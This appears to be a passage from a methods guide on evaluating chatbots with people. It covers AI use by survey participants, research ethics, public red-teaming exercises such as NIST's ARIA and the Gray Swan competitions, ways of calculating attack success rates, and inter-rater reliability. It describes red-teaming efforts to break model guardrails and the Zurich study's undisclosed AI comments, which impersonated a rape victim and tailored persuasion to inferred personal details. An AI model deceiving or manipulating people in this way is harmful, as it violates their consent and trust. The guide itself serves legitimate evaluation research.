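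The simplest countermeasure is to ask participants not to use AI. In a second experiment with 720 people on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues found that a direct request, combined with blocking copy and paste, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.8%. A vague request to use one's own words had no clear effect. Only 11 of the 31 workers identified by the most reliable signs of AI use admitted using a language model. Blocking copy and paste also prevents researchers from observing pasting, which is one of the best signs of AI use.

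Bot tests do little to stop human participants from getting help from AI. In a pilot on Prolific, Rilla, Werner and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, though this doesn't prove that they used AI (*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 2026). According to an earlier version of the paper, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), the main study added checkpoints where participants had to confirm that they weren't bots, and only 0.2% failed to get through.

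The best single test in the study by Zhang and colleagues was a record of how people typed. It caught all the agents that worked alone except one, whose designer knew the tests in advance and could practise on them. That agent was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. This financial deterrent will weaken if such agents become cheaper to run, so the researchers recommend changing the tests regularly.

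Supervision is more reliable. Researchers can watch participants in a laboratory or over video, as Rilla and colleagues suggest, but this takes far more staff time and may discourage people who were already hard to recruit. A compromise is to supervise a small part of the sample and check whether the rest give similar answers.

### Ethics review, consent and harm

Filming participants or recording their typing raises privacy questions, which are among the issues an ethics committee considers. These committees are independent of the research team and decide whether a study's risks are justified and whether participants will know what they are agreeing to. The Los Alamos committee approved the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues before anyone enrolled. Participants consented in writing and completed safety training, and staff watched them while they worked. US law may not require ethics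 review for research without federal funding, which could include a company's own tests, but the Los Alamos team recommends seeking it anyway.

Consent for a chatbot study should cover what happens to the conversations. People who bring their own health questions, as in the user study by Sayres and colleagues, may reveal things they haven't told their families. They need to know who will read the logs, whether the developer can train on them and how to have them deleted.

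Participants who try to make a chatbot produce harmful output, such as racial abuse, will see it if they succeed, and a rater may see hundreds of examples. Researchers can describe the material beforehand, let people skip items and limit session length. People should also be able to stop without losing their pay, because otherwise those who most need the money will find it hardest to leave.

These protections can affect the results because the people who leave are often those most upset by the material. Suppose that 20 of 100 raters belong to the group targeted by a set of insults and judge 90% of the insults harmful, while the other 80 judge 50% harmful. The average is 58%. If half of the targeted group leaves, the average falls to about 54%, and the model looks slightly safer because its insults drove those raters away. Participants should still be free to leave. Researchers can report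 who left and reweight the remaining ratings, but this may not fully correct the average, since the people who left may have judged the insults more harshly than members of the same group who stayed.

**Deception.** Researchers sometimes can't tell participants everything in advance. If people know that a chatbot's answer contains a deliberate error, the study can't measure whether they would have noticed it. Ethics committees often allow this kind of deception if the risk is low, there is no good alternative and the researchers explain everything afterwards. This debriefing should include the correct answers. Otherwise, a participant in the Oxford trial whose chatbot mistook gallstones for indigestion might remember the wrong answer the next time she has stomach pain.

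### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Reddit users without asking for their consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to persuade them otherwise. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. In one comment the AI posed as a rape victim, and in another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model guessed personal details such as the member's age, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, so that the first could tailor its argument. Members didn't learn about the experiment until the moderators told them in April 2025.

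The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They argued that a realistic test of AI persuasion required people to be unaware of it, that they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said the university's ethics committee had approved the study. According to the university, the committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

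The researchers' concern about realism was reasonable, because people may well react differently when they know they are arguing with a machine. The moderators noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion using saved posts from the same forum, without experimenting on its members. But that method shows only how persuasive raters find a reply, not whether it changes the mind of the person who asked.

The team could have recruited people who agreed to debate with strangers, told them that some of the strangers might be AI, and revealed which ones afterwards. These participants would have been more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, so the test would have been less realistic, but everyone would have chosen to take part. Even if secrecy had been necessary, the AI could have argued its case without pretending to be a rape victim.

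## Running a red-teaming exercise with members of the public

Public red teaming doesn't usually need deception, because participants know that they are talking to an AI and that their job is to make it fail. The harder problem is interpreting their successes. NIST worked on this in a 2024 pilot of its ARIA programme. Five organisations submitted seven chatbot-like applications for three scenarios: TV spoilers, meal planning and travel (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

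NIST tested the applications at three levels: model testing, in which staff ran a fixed script of prompts; red teaming by members of the public; and field testing. Annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the three levels, so the pilot allows a rough comparison between attack and ordinary use.

### Defining a violation

Organisers have to decide what counts as a successful attack before the exercise starts. In ARIA, each scenario had a guardrail, a rule about what the application should tell users and what it should withhold. In the TV scenario, the application had to answer questions about a series up to a given episode without revealing anything about later ones. NIST (2025) counted a violation if an application released prohibited content or withheld permitted content.

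Counting both leaks and needless refusals as violations stops an application from passing by refusing everything. If testers ask 50 permitted and 50 prohibited questions, an application that refuses all of them leaks nothing but still has 50 violations. However, a single violation rate mixes the two kinds of failure, so it is better to report them separately.

The wording given to testers should also match the wording given to assessors. The pilot plan by Schwartz and colleagues did not allow the application to reveal any information about the series after the cut-off episode. But the instructions to testers gave examples such as "key plot details" that would spoil the suspense. A tester who got the application to reveal a trivial fact from a later episode might not have realised that this was a violation.

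Some violations are also much worse than others. In the meal-planning scenario, a recipe containing nuts for someone with a nut allergy counted as a violation, but so did a slow recipe for someone who had asked for a quick one. Organisers can grade violations by severity, but this adds another judgement on which assessors may disagree.

### Writing the scenarios

NIST used harmless scenarios as stand-ins for more serious risks. TV spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, meal planning for biased treatment of different groups, and travel planning for false statements made with confidence. This let any adult take part without security clearance, a biology degree, or exposure to dangerous material.

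However, the stand-ins weaken construct validity. Developers train models to withhold dangerous information, and probably put much less work into protecting the endings of TV series. An application that gives away spoilers in 20% of attacks could give away dangerous information far less often, or more often if the spoiler rule is simple and the line between safe and dangerous information is hard to define.

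Scenarios written in one country may also miss harms in another. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise on bias across nine countries and languages, partly online and partly in person. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first multilingual and multicultural exercise of its kind focused on Asia-Pacific. A scenario translated from English would be unlikely to reveal a stereotype that exists only in Indonesia, for example. But local scenarios make countries harder to compare. If testers in one country find twice as many failures, the model may be worse in their language, or their scenario may have made failures easier to produce.

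The type of system tested also limits the conclusions. At the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, members of the public attacked chatbots from several developers. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) notes that the exercise covered only text models. The exercise therefore provided no evidence about fake photographs or cloned voices. According to the same source, Humane Intelligence's researchers cautioned that such events can't replace other safeguards.

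### Briefing the testers

ARIA's red teamers and field testers received different instructions. Red teamers were told to "break" the guardrails and given examples of what would count. Field testers were asked to imagine an ordinary need, such as planning a trip, and chat until they felt they had enough information. Before each scenario, they could try an application on a topic of their choice, which gave beginners some practice.

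A briefing for red teamers can suggest ways to attack the system. Suggestions help beginners, but they also affect what testers find. If the suggestions cover only failures the developer already knows about, testers may spend most of the day rediscovering them. One solution is to give the suggestions to a random half of the testers and compare what the two halves find.

Testers also need the same limit on time or attempts. *ARIA AI "Red Team" Challenge*, a blog post by a pseudonymous participant, mentions a limit of ten prompts per dialogue that the platform didn't enforce. The blogger had also practised on one application without submitting the results. This is only one person's account, but extra attempts can matter a great deal. If each prompt has an independent 5% chance of causing a violation, a tester has a 40% chance of causing at least one within ten prompts and an 87% chance within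 40.

### Setting incentives

If organisers pay $50 for every accepted violation, a tester who finds one weakness can earn $1,000 in a day by submitting 20 slight variations of it, while someone who spends the same day finding a new kind of failure earns $50. Organisers who want variety should pay mainly for the first example of each kind of failure, plus a flat fee for everyone's time.

A prize for finding many different failures gives testers a reason to abandon an attack as soon as it works, so the exercise will give a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed. Organisers who want both a variety of failures and a reliable success rate can run an open search first and then have a new group make a fixed number of attempts.

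In a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, the leaderboard ranked participants by unique breaks and then by speed. The top five all had 924 breaks, which was probably the maximum, so only speed separated them. Rewarding speed encourages people to reuse attacks that already work. Gray Swan described the leaders as some of the best AI red teamers in the world, so their success is poor evidence of what lay participants can do.

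Selecting testers through a competition can turn a lay sample into an expert one. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join ARIA's online red-teaming event, and 457 people enrolled. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers (the top 7% of those enrolled) for a second exercise in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. The chosen testers worked in two teams on systems from four developers, looking for failures in six risk categories.

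### Logging the sessions

Organisers should log every attempt, including the failures, because otherwise they can't calculate a success rate. They also need to record the tester, the scenario and the exact model version. NIST required each application to start every session in the same state, so that one person's attack couldn't change it for the next person. The pseudonymous blogger nevertheless suspected that one model had learned from an earlier session. Random variation between answers could also explain what the blogger saw, and organisers can check for this by repeating the same script at intervals.

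A log may not show where one attack ends and another begins, since ten messages could be ten separate attacks or one long one. NIST therefore asked red teamers afterwards how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, how much effort the attacks took, and whether success was obvious.

### Adjudicating the submissions

Testers shouldn't make the final decision on whether their attacks succeeded, especially if a prize depends on it. But independent judges don't always agree with each other. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022), an early study at the AI company Anthropic, crowd workers attacked models of different sizes in open-ended conversations. Agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was low. Those models are now obsolete, but open-ended attacks are still hard to judge.

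In the ARIA pilot, four annotators made 964 judgements about guardrails. They answered "yes" (there was a violation) 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In the other 223 cases they made no determination, because they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier question. The violation rate depends on which of these judgements go into the denominator.

| Judgements included | Violations | Total | Rate |
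|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" and "no" | 185 | 630 | 29% |
| Also "unable to determine" | 185 | 741 | 25% |
| All judgements | 185 | 964 | 19% |
| Calibrated judgements | 49 | 267 | 18% |

The 19% rate counts every unresolved case as a non-violation, so it may be too low. The earlier question seems to have been whether the response addressed the user's query. An application that ignored a permitted question may have withheld permitted content, which NIST counts as a violation. If all 334 unresolved cases were violations, which is very unlikely, the rate would be 54%.

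Calibration usually means getting annotators to apply a question in the same way. The 267 calibrated judgements may cover a different mix of dialogues, so the lower rate with calibration (18%, compared with 29%) doesn't by itself show that calibration removed false alarms.

The 508 dialogues include scripted tests and ordinary use as well as attacks, so none of the four figures is an attack success rate. They also aren't the share of dialogues with a violation, because there were more judgements than dialogues and so some dialogues counted more than once. A dialogue that three annotators marked as a violation would have added three to the total.

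Even reliable assessors can overstate a low violation rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sessions contain a violation, and that assessors catch 90% of these but wrongly flag 5% of the other sessions. They will flag 18 sessions with violations and 49 without, so the reported rate will be 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. Researchers can remove many of the false alarms by reviewing every flagged session a second time, and can estimate how many violations the assessors missed by reviewing some of the unflagged ones.

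### Choosing a denominator

Even when everyone agrees on which attempts succeeded, the success rate can vary depending on whether it is calculated per attempt, submission, session or tester. In an invented exercise, 50 testers make 1,000 attempts in 200 sessions. They submit 100 of the attempts as successes, and assessors accept 60. The accepted attempts come from 40 sessions and 15 testers.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
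|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |
| Sessions with a success | 40 / 200 | 20% |
| Testers with a success | 15 / 50 | 30% |
| Submissions that assessors accepted | 60 / 100 | 60% |

A developer might advertise the 6%, while a newspaper might report that 60% of attacks succeeded. The last row mostly measures how well testers judge their own work, so evaluators shouldn't present it as the model's failure rate. The rate per attempt is useful when each attempt takes the attacker time, effort or money, and the rate per tester is useful when one success is enough to do harm.

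The number of successes alone is even less informative. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 people in the CAMLIS exercise found 139 new ways to get past safeguards in two days. This count shows that the systems had many weaknesses, but not how reliably each attack worked or whether one system accounted for most of them.

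### Testers' perceptions and annotators' labels

NIST asked testers what they thought of the applications and compared their answers with the annotators' labels. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for three of the applications, based on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions. All the answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. The columns involve different models and tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

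| | Travel | TV spoilers | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming: testers' overall score | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming: annotators' overall score | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Field testing: testers' overall score | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing: annotators' overall score | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Guardrail violations in red teaming (annotators) | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Guardrail violations in field testing (annotators) | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

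In five of the six comparisons of overall scores, testers saw less risk than annotators. Testers may have missed problems, but the two groups also answered different questions. For example, annotators scored all three applications at about 7.4 for low-value information in field testing, but the field testers' score didn't include a matching item.

The exception was field testing of the TV application, in which testers gave worse scores than annotators did. Testers gave the application a middling 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but the best possible score, 0.0, on whether it had revealed spoilers. Annotators gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations. One explanation is that someone who hasn't seen a series can't always recognise a spoiler. Another is that the application withheld harmless information, which would count as a violation and also annoy its users. Scoring leaks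 and refusals separately would help to decide between these explanations.

Red teamers' own reports of successful attacks also produced lower scores than the annotators' verdicts on guardrails (3.13 against 5.40 for the TV application). This gap could arise even if red teamers reported their successes accurately. Someone who tries five attacks in one dialogue and succeeds once has a success rate of 20%, but an annotator who judges the whole dialogue will record a violation. For a proper comparison, organisers should ask red teamers and annotators about the same attempt, in the same words.

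### Success rates and harm in ordinary use

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that work. Because most users never attack a chatbot, a chatbot with a lower rate can still be more harmful. Suppose that red teamers break chatbot A in 25% of attempts and chatbot B in 5%, and that one conversation in 10,000 involves a similar attack. Attacks would then cause 25 failures per million conversations with A and 5 with B. But if B, unlike A, also gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations, that adds about 1,000 failures per million.

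As expected, ARIA's annotators gave all three applications higher scores for guardrail violations in red teaming than in field testing, although the gap was small for the travel application. Greenberg and colleagues didn't calculate the uncertainty in these scores, and with so few testers some of the differences could be due to chance.

Red teaming didn't always produce the worst score. Greenberg and colleagues used the highest score from the three levels of testing as each application's overall score. This came from red teaming for the travel application (2.88), field testing for the TV application (4.29), and the scripted test for the meal planner (6.30). The researchers warn that the meal planner's score comes from small samples. Taking the maximum makes this problem worse, because the level with the most chance errors tends to determine the result.

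With enough attempts, almost any system will fail at least once. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, describes a more recent contest, also hosted by Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to get AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email) to take harmful actions. They broke all 13 models at least once, but each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. A model that fails once in 5,000 independent attempts has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 19,000.

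The differences between the models were more informative. Testers found far more successful attacks against some models than others, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. Ranking models this way can still mislead if the best testers concentrate on certain models. Replaying the same saved attacks against every model is fairer, but the result depends on which attacks are used. CAISI found that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse wasn't true. A set of attacks collected from weak models would therefore make a robust model look safer than it is.

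### When testers find nothing

If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit. To bring it down to 0.1%, the organisers would need 3,000 attempts without a success.

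A limit of 1% isn't very reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If the true rate were 1%, someone who made 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are also rarely independent, because each person has habits and favourite ideas. If the 300 attempts came from ten people who made 30 each, and each person spent the day on variations of one idea of their own, the exercise tested only ten ideas and the upper limit would be about 26%. The right limit is probably between this and the 1% for fully independent attempts. Recruiting 100 people to make three attempts each would usually be more informative than asking ten people to make 30 each.

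Successes can also cluster by tester. The ten leaders in Gray Swan's competition with the UK AI Security Institute had 8,955 breaks between them. Treating these as 8,955 independent observations would make the confidence interval much too narrow. Analysts can avoid this by resampling whole testers instead of single attempts when they calculate the interval. They can also check how much the result changes when they leave out the most successful tester.

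No formula can correct for testers who weren't skilled enough to find the weaknesses. Organisers can check the testers' skill by planting known weaknesses in a test version. If the testers find only two out of ten, their failure to find anything in the real system is weak evidence that it is safe.

### Reporting the results

The published results should include the definition of a violation, the number of testers and attempts, the instructions, the incentives and the unresolved cases. Organisers can publish all of this without publishing the attacks, which they can send privately to the developers. NIST's plan for the pilot barred developers from advertising their participation or making claims about performance. This rule is sensible because a developer could otherwise advertise a system as "tested by the public" even if it did badly.

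Whoever controls publication of a red-teaming exercise can keep outsiders from seeing the results, as the CAMLIS exercise shows. A participant writes in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the testers' report on what they found never came out. The Decoder says the reasons were reportedly political. Without the report, outsiders can't check the 139 findings or find out whether the developers fixed the weaknesses.

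In September 2026, NIST released the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* by Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues. NIST says the manual outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

### The debate over public participation

Kennedy and colleagues argue that a developer's own testers are often too similar to one another and rely too much on the developer's categories of harm. A national exercise can draw on people who know how an insult or a piece of advice would be understood where they live. It can also help small companies that can't afford a red team. Kennedy and colleagues include organisers of the exercises they describe, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their argument is still plausible, and it fits the study by Pfohl and colleagues, in which consumers reported more bias than experts.

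Critics doubt that such exercises achieve as much as their organisers claim. In "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" (2024), Feffer and colleagues found little agreement about what red teaming should cover, how to run it or what to disclose. They argued that presenting it as a remedy for every AI risk comes close to security theatre. This is a strong objection to using red teaming to certify that a system is safe, but a weaker one to using it to find faults, because a reproducible failure is real even if the exercise was badly organised.

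Drawing on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) ask in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* who gets to define problematic behaviour, and whether the public is being protected or merely used as a resource. They want the public to do more than attack finished systems. In the ARIA pilot, NIST wrote the scenarios and guardrails, and members of the public tried to break them. NIST did ask red teamers whether they had come across harms outside the scenario, but by then the scenarios and the main measure of success were fixed.

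Letting a community help define the violations would address part of this criticism, but it would take more time and make the results less comparable. Participants might care more about a benefits chatbot that wrongly discourages people from applying than about one that can be made to swear. The developer would also have to agree in advance to respond to what participants find, since otherwise they would be testing the system for free with little influence over it.

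It is still unclear how much the public adds to a good professional team. The three exercises that Kennedy and colleagues describe had no comparison group of in-house testers. A better test would give both groups the same system and number of hours, and have assessors judge the results without knowing who produced them. The public could find fewer failures than the professionals and still add useful findings. For example, if the professionals found 30 distinct failures and the public found 20, including 12 that the professionals missed, leaving the public out would mean missing more than a quarter of the 42 known failures.

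## Measuring agreement between raters and deciding how many to use

People who judge the same output often disagree. Ganguli and colleagues found such disagreement in verdicts on red-team attacks, and ARIA's annotators often could not reach a verdict. Before researchers report that 20% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, they need to know how much that figure depends on who did the rating.

### Cohen's kappa

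The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but this can be high even when one rater's answers are worthless. Suppose one rater reads 200 dialogues carefully and marks 20 as harmful, while another marks all 200 as harmless without reading them. They agree on 180 dialogues, or 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each of them gives each answer:

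> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a careful rater answers "harmless" 90% of the time and a lazy one always does. They agree 90% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so here it is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement below the chance level gives a negative value.

The next table shows two other sets of 200 dialogues. In both, the raters disagree on 20 dialogues, and each rater marks ten of these as harmful.

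| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 10 | 90 |
| Both say harmless | 170 | 90 |
| Raters disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

If two raters agree on 90% of items, their kappa still depends on how common harm is. When harm is rare and each rater labels 10% of items "harmful", chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. When harm is common and each rater labels half the items "harmful", chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80.

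The lower kappa reflects real disagreement about which dialogues are harmful. In the first set, both raters marked only 10 of the 30 dialogues that at least one of them marked as harmful. In the second set, both marked 90 of 110. The first kappa is also less precise, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the second.

However, kappa can also fall when raters are just as accurate but harmful dialogues are rarer. Two raters might each catch 90% of harmful dialogues, wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half of the dialogues are harmful, they agree 86% of the time and kappa is 0.72. If only 2% are harmful, they agree 90% of the time, but kappa is 0.23. A kappa from a red-teaming exercise therefore can't be compared directly with one from ordinary use, where harm is much rarer. It helps to publish the full table of joint answers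 along with kappa.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa works for two raters who judged the same items, and it treats all disagreements as equally serious. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, compares it with three related coefficients.

| Coefficient | Raters | Type of answer | Allows missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered categories | No |
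| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered categories or a numerical scale | No |
| Fleiss's kappa | Any number | Unordered categories | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Any | Yes |

Krippendorff's alpha is usually the best choice for crowd ratings, because each person tends to judge only some of the items. It compares two kinds of disagreement:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

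Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings, whatever item they belong to. For yes/no answers, the disagreement between two ratings is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. On a five-point scale, researchers often square the distance between the ratings, so a 1 and a 5 count as 16 times the disagreement of a 1 and a 2.

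In the set where harm is rare, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. The two coefficients differ more when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose the first rater marked all 20 disputed dialogues as harmful and the second marked none. Kappa would rise to 0.46, because raters who differ in strictness agree less often by chance. Alpha would stay at 0.45, because it estimates chance agreement from both raters' pooled ratings. It seems wrong for a consistent difference in strictness to improve a measure of agreement, although the effect here is small.

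Social scientists often require an alpha of at least 0.80, and use data with an alpha between about 0.67 and 0.80 only for tentative conclusions. These cut-offs are conventions, and the agreement needed depends on how the ratings will be used. Ratings with an alpha of 0.60 may be enough to detect a large difference between two chatbots, but they would be a poor basis for banning an individual user.

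### One rater and the average of several

Kappa and alpha normally describe how reliable one person's rating is. If researchers use the average of several ratings, that average is more reliable, because random errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability R of one:

> reliability of the average = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

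If one rater has a reliability of 0.30, the average of 3 raters' scores has a reliability of 0.56, the average of 5 has 0.68, and the average of 10 has 0.81. Each additional rater helps less than the one before, and reaching 0.90 takes 21 raters.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that many researchers use averaged ratings but report only the reliability of single ones, which makes their data seem less reliable than they are. For example, 13 people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs in the WordSim-353 dataset. A single rater had a reliability of 0.59, but the average of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95. Researchers who use the dataset as a benchmark rely on the averages, so 0.95 is the relevant figure for them.

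Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of a single rater as well as that of the average, because averaging many ratings can produce high reliability even when the instructions are bad. If the instructions are so vague that a single rater has a reliability of only 0.10, the average of 36 raters still reaches 0.80. Readers who see the low single-rater figure can tell that the raters may not have understood the question.

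The Spearman-Brown formula applies to averages of numerical ratings. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes, but researchers can estimate the reliability of a majority vote by collecting a second set of ratings or by repeatedly resampling the ones they have. The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that raters make independent errors. If most raters share a mistake, adding more raters won't correct it.

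### More items or more raters per item

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 dialogues or ten for each of 100. The better choice depends on what the team wants to know.

To estimate the overall share of harmful dialogues, it should rate as many dialogues as possible. Suppose that a single rater has a reliability of 0.30, that every rating comes from a different person, and that raters mark about half of the dialogues as harmful. These are the 95% margins of error:

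- 1,000 dialogues with one rating each: 3.1 points
- 200 dialogues with five ratings each: 4.6 points
- 100 dialogues with ten ratings each: 6.0 points

Another rating of the same dialogue adds less information than a rating of a new one, because ratings of the same dialogue partly repeat each other. But if the team wants to know *which* dialogues are harmful so that it can fix them, one rating per dialogue is weak evidence. Increasing the number of raters from one to ten raises the reliability of each dialogue's score from 0.30 to 0.81.

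A third purpose is to check how well a model predicts human ratings, for example when a developer wants to replace human raters with an automatic classifier. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated two classifiers, one of which matched the raters better. They based the simulations on five real datasets and varied the total number of ratings and the number per item to see when a statistical test could detect this difference.

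The best number of ratings per item depended on how they scored the classifiers. When they counted how often a classifier matched the raters' most common answer, one or two ratings per item worked best for four of the five datasets. When they compared the full spread of answers, dozens of ratings per item worked better. In the simulation based on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, scoring by the most common answer required 1,000 ratings, with one per conversation, while scoring by the full spread required only 500, with 80 per conversation.

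That second design covers only about six conversations, which seems too few for a real evaluation. The simulation made one classifier worse by adding the same proportion of noise to its answers on every item, so a few items could reveal the difference. A real classifier might fail only on medical conversations. If these make up 10% of the total, a random sample of six has a 53% chance of including none. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study other kinds of error or check their results with newly collected ratings.

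Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that researchers often need more than ten. This is good advice for measuring the range of opinion, but less so for predicting majority labels, where their simulations mostly favoured more items. Similarly, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, with a large enough budget and under certain assumptions, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones.

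A team with several aims can combine the two designs. With 1,000 ratings, it could rate 800 dialogues once and another 20 ten times each. The 800 would give a good estimate of the overall rate, and the 20 would show roughly how much raters disagree.

A study can collect too few judgments in total, however the team divides them. Suppose raters prefer a new chatbot to the old one in 55% of comparisons. A study would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this preference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 comparisons, the chance is about one in six. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that many studies comparing generative models would need substantially more judgments to detect differences reliably.

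### Repeated ratings by the same person

Researchers rarely collect every rating from a different person. If 50 people give 20 ratings each, the study has 1,000 ratings, but some people are stricter than others and their strictness affects all 20 of their ratings. The intraclass correlation measures how similar ratings by the same person are. If it is 0.10, lasting differences between raters account for 10% of the variation in the ratings. The effective number of ratings is then:

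> total ratings / (1 + (ratings per person − 1) × intraclass correlation)

The effective sample size here is 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.10), or about 345, so the study is as precise as one with 345 ratings from 345 different people. If half of the ratings are "harmful", the margin of error is 5.3 points, instead of the 3.1 points it would be with 1,000 independent ratings.

| Raters | Ratings each | Effective number of ratings |
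|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 714 |
| 50 | 20 | 345 |
| 10 | 100 | 92 |

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show that ignoring which rater gave each rating can make results look stronger than they are. They simulated a comparison of two models using DICES and calculated the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored raters' identities and 0.045 when they accounted for them. In a dataset of social media comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, accounting for identities raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Researchers can make this correction only if they have an identifier for each rater,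 which many public datasets omit.

When the same people rate two chatbots, their general strictness cancels out of the comparison. But a rater may also like one chatbot's style, and this preference doesn't cancel out however many dialogues he reads. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for the error that remains in comparisons between models when every rater judges every item:

> error = A / items + B / raters + C / (items × raters)

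A measures how much the models' relative performance varies between items, B measures how much raters differ in their preferences between models, and C covers everything else. Suppose A is 6, B is 0.5, C is 20, and the variance of the real differences between models is 1. The reliability of the comparison is then 1 / (1 + error).

| Raters | Items | Ratings per model | Error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
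| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.165 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.130 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.150 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.526 | 0.66 |

The first three designs are about equally good. The last is much worse because its result depends on one person's taste. The earlier advice to collect one rating per dialogue still applies, since those 1,000 ratings came from 1,000 different people.

### Disagreement in the DICES dataset

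The discussion so far has treated disagreement as error to average away, but people can also disagree because they have had different experiences. Two people may both understand a joke and the question about it, yet disagree about whether the joke is offensive.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to record such differences. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part, 173 people in the US and India rated 990 conversations, with about 70 ratings per conversation. In the other, 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy.

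Some of the conversations are ambiguous. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, reproduces one in which a user gives short replies to a chatbot's friendly questions. The chatbot then says, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason. One rater might read it as considerate and another as rejecting someone who sounds unhappy.

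Aroyo and colleagues recruited the 123 raters to represent different ethnic and age groups, and found that some groups agreed among themselves more than others. The ranking of the groups depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest reliability coefficient, but White raters had the largest share who chose the most popular answer. This may be because the second measure doesn't correct for chance, so a group that rates almost everything "safe" will score highly on it.

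Agreement within groups also does not mean that the groups agree with each other, since two groups could give opposite answers even if each were perfectly consistent. Aroyo and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which African American and LGBTQ raters differed significantly from other raters in their judgements of toxic comments.

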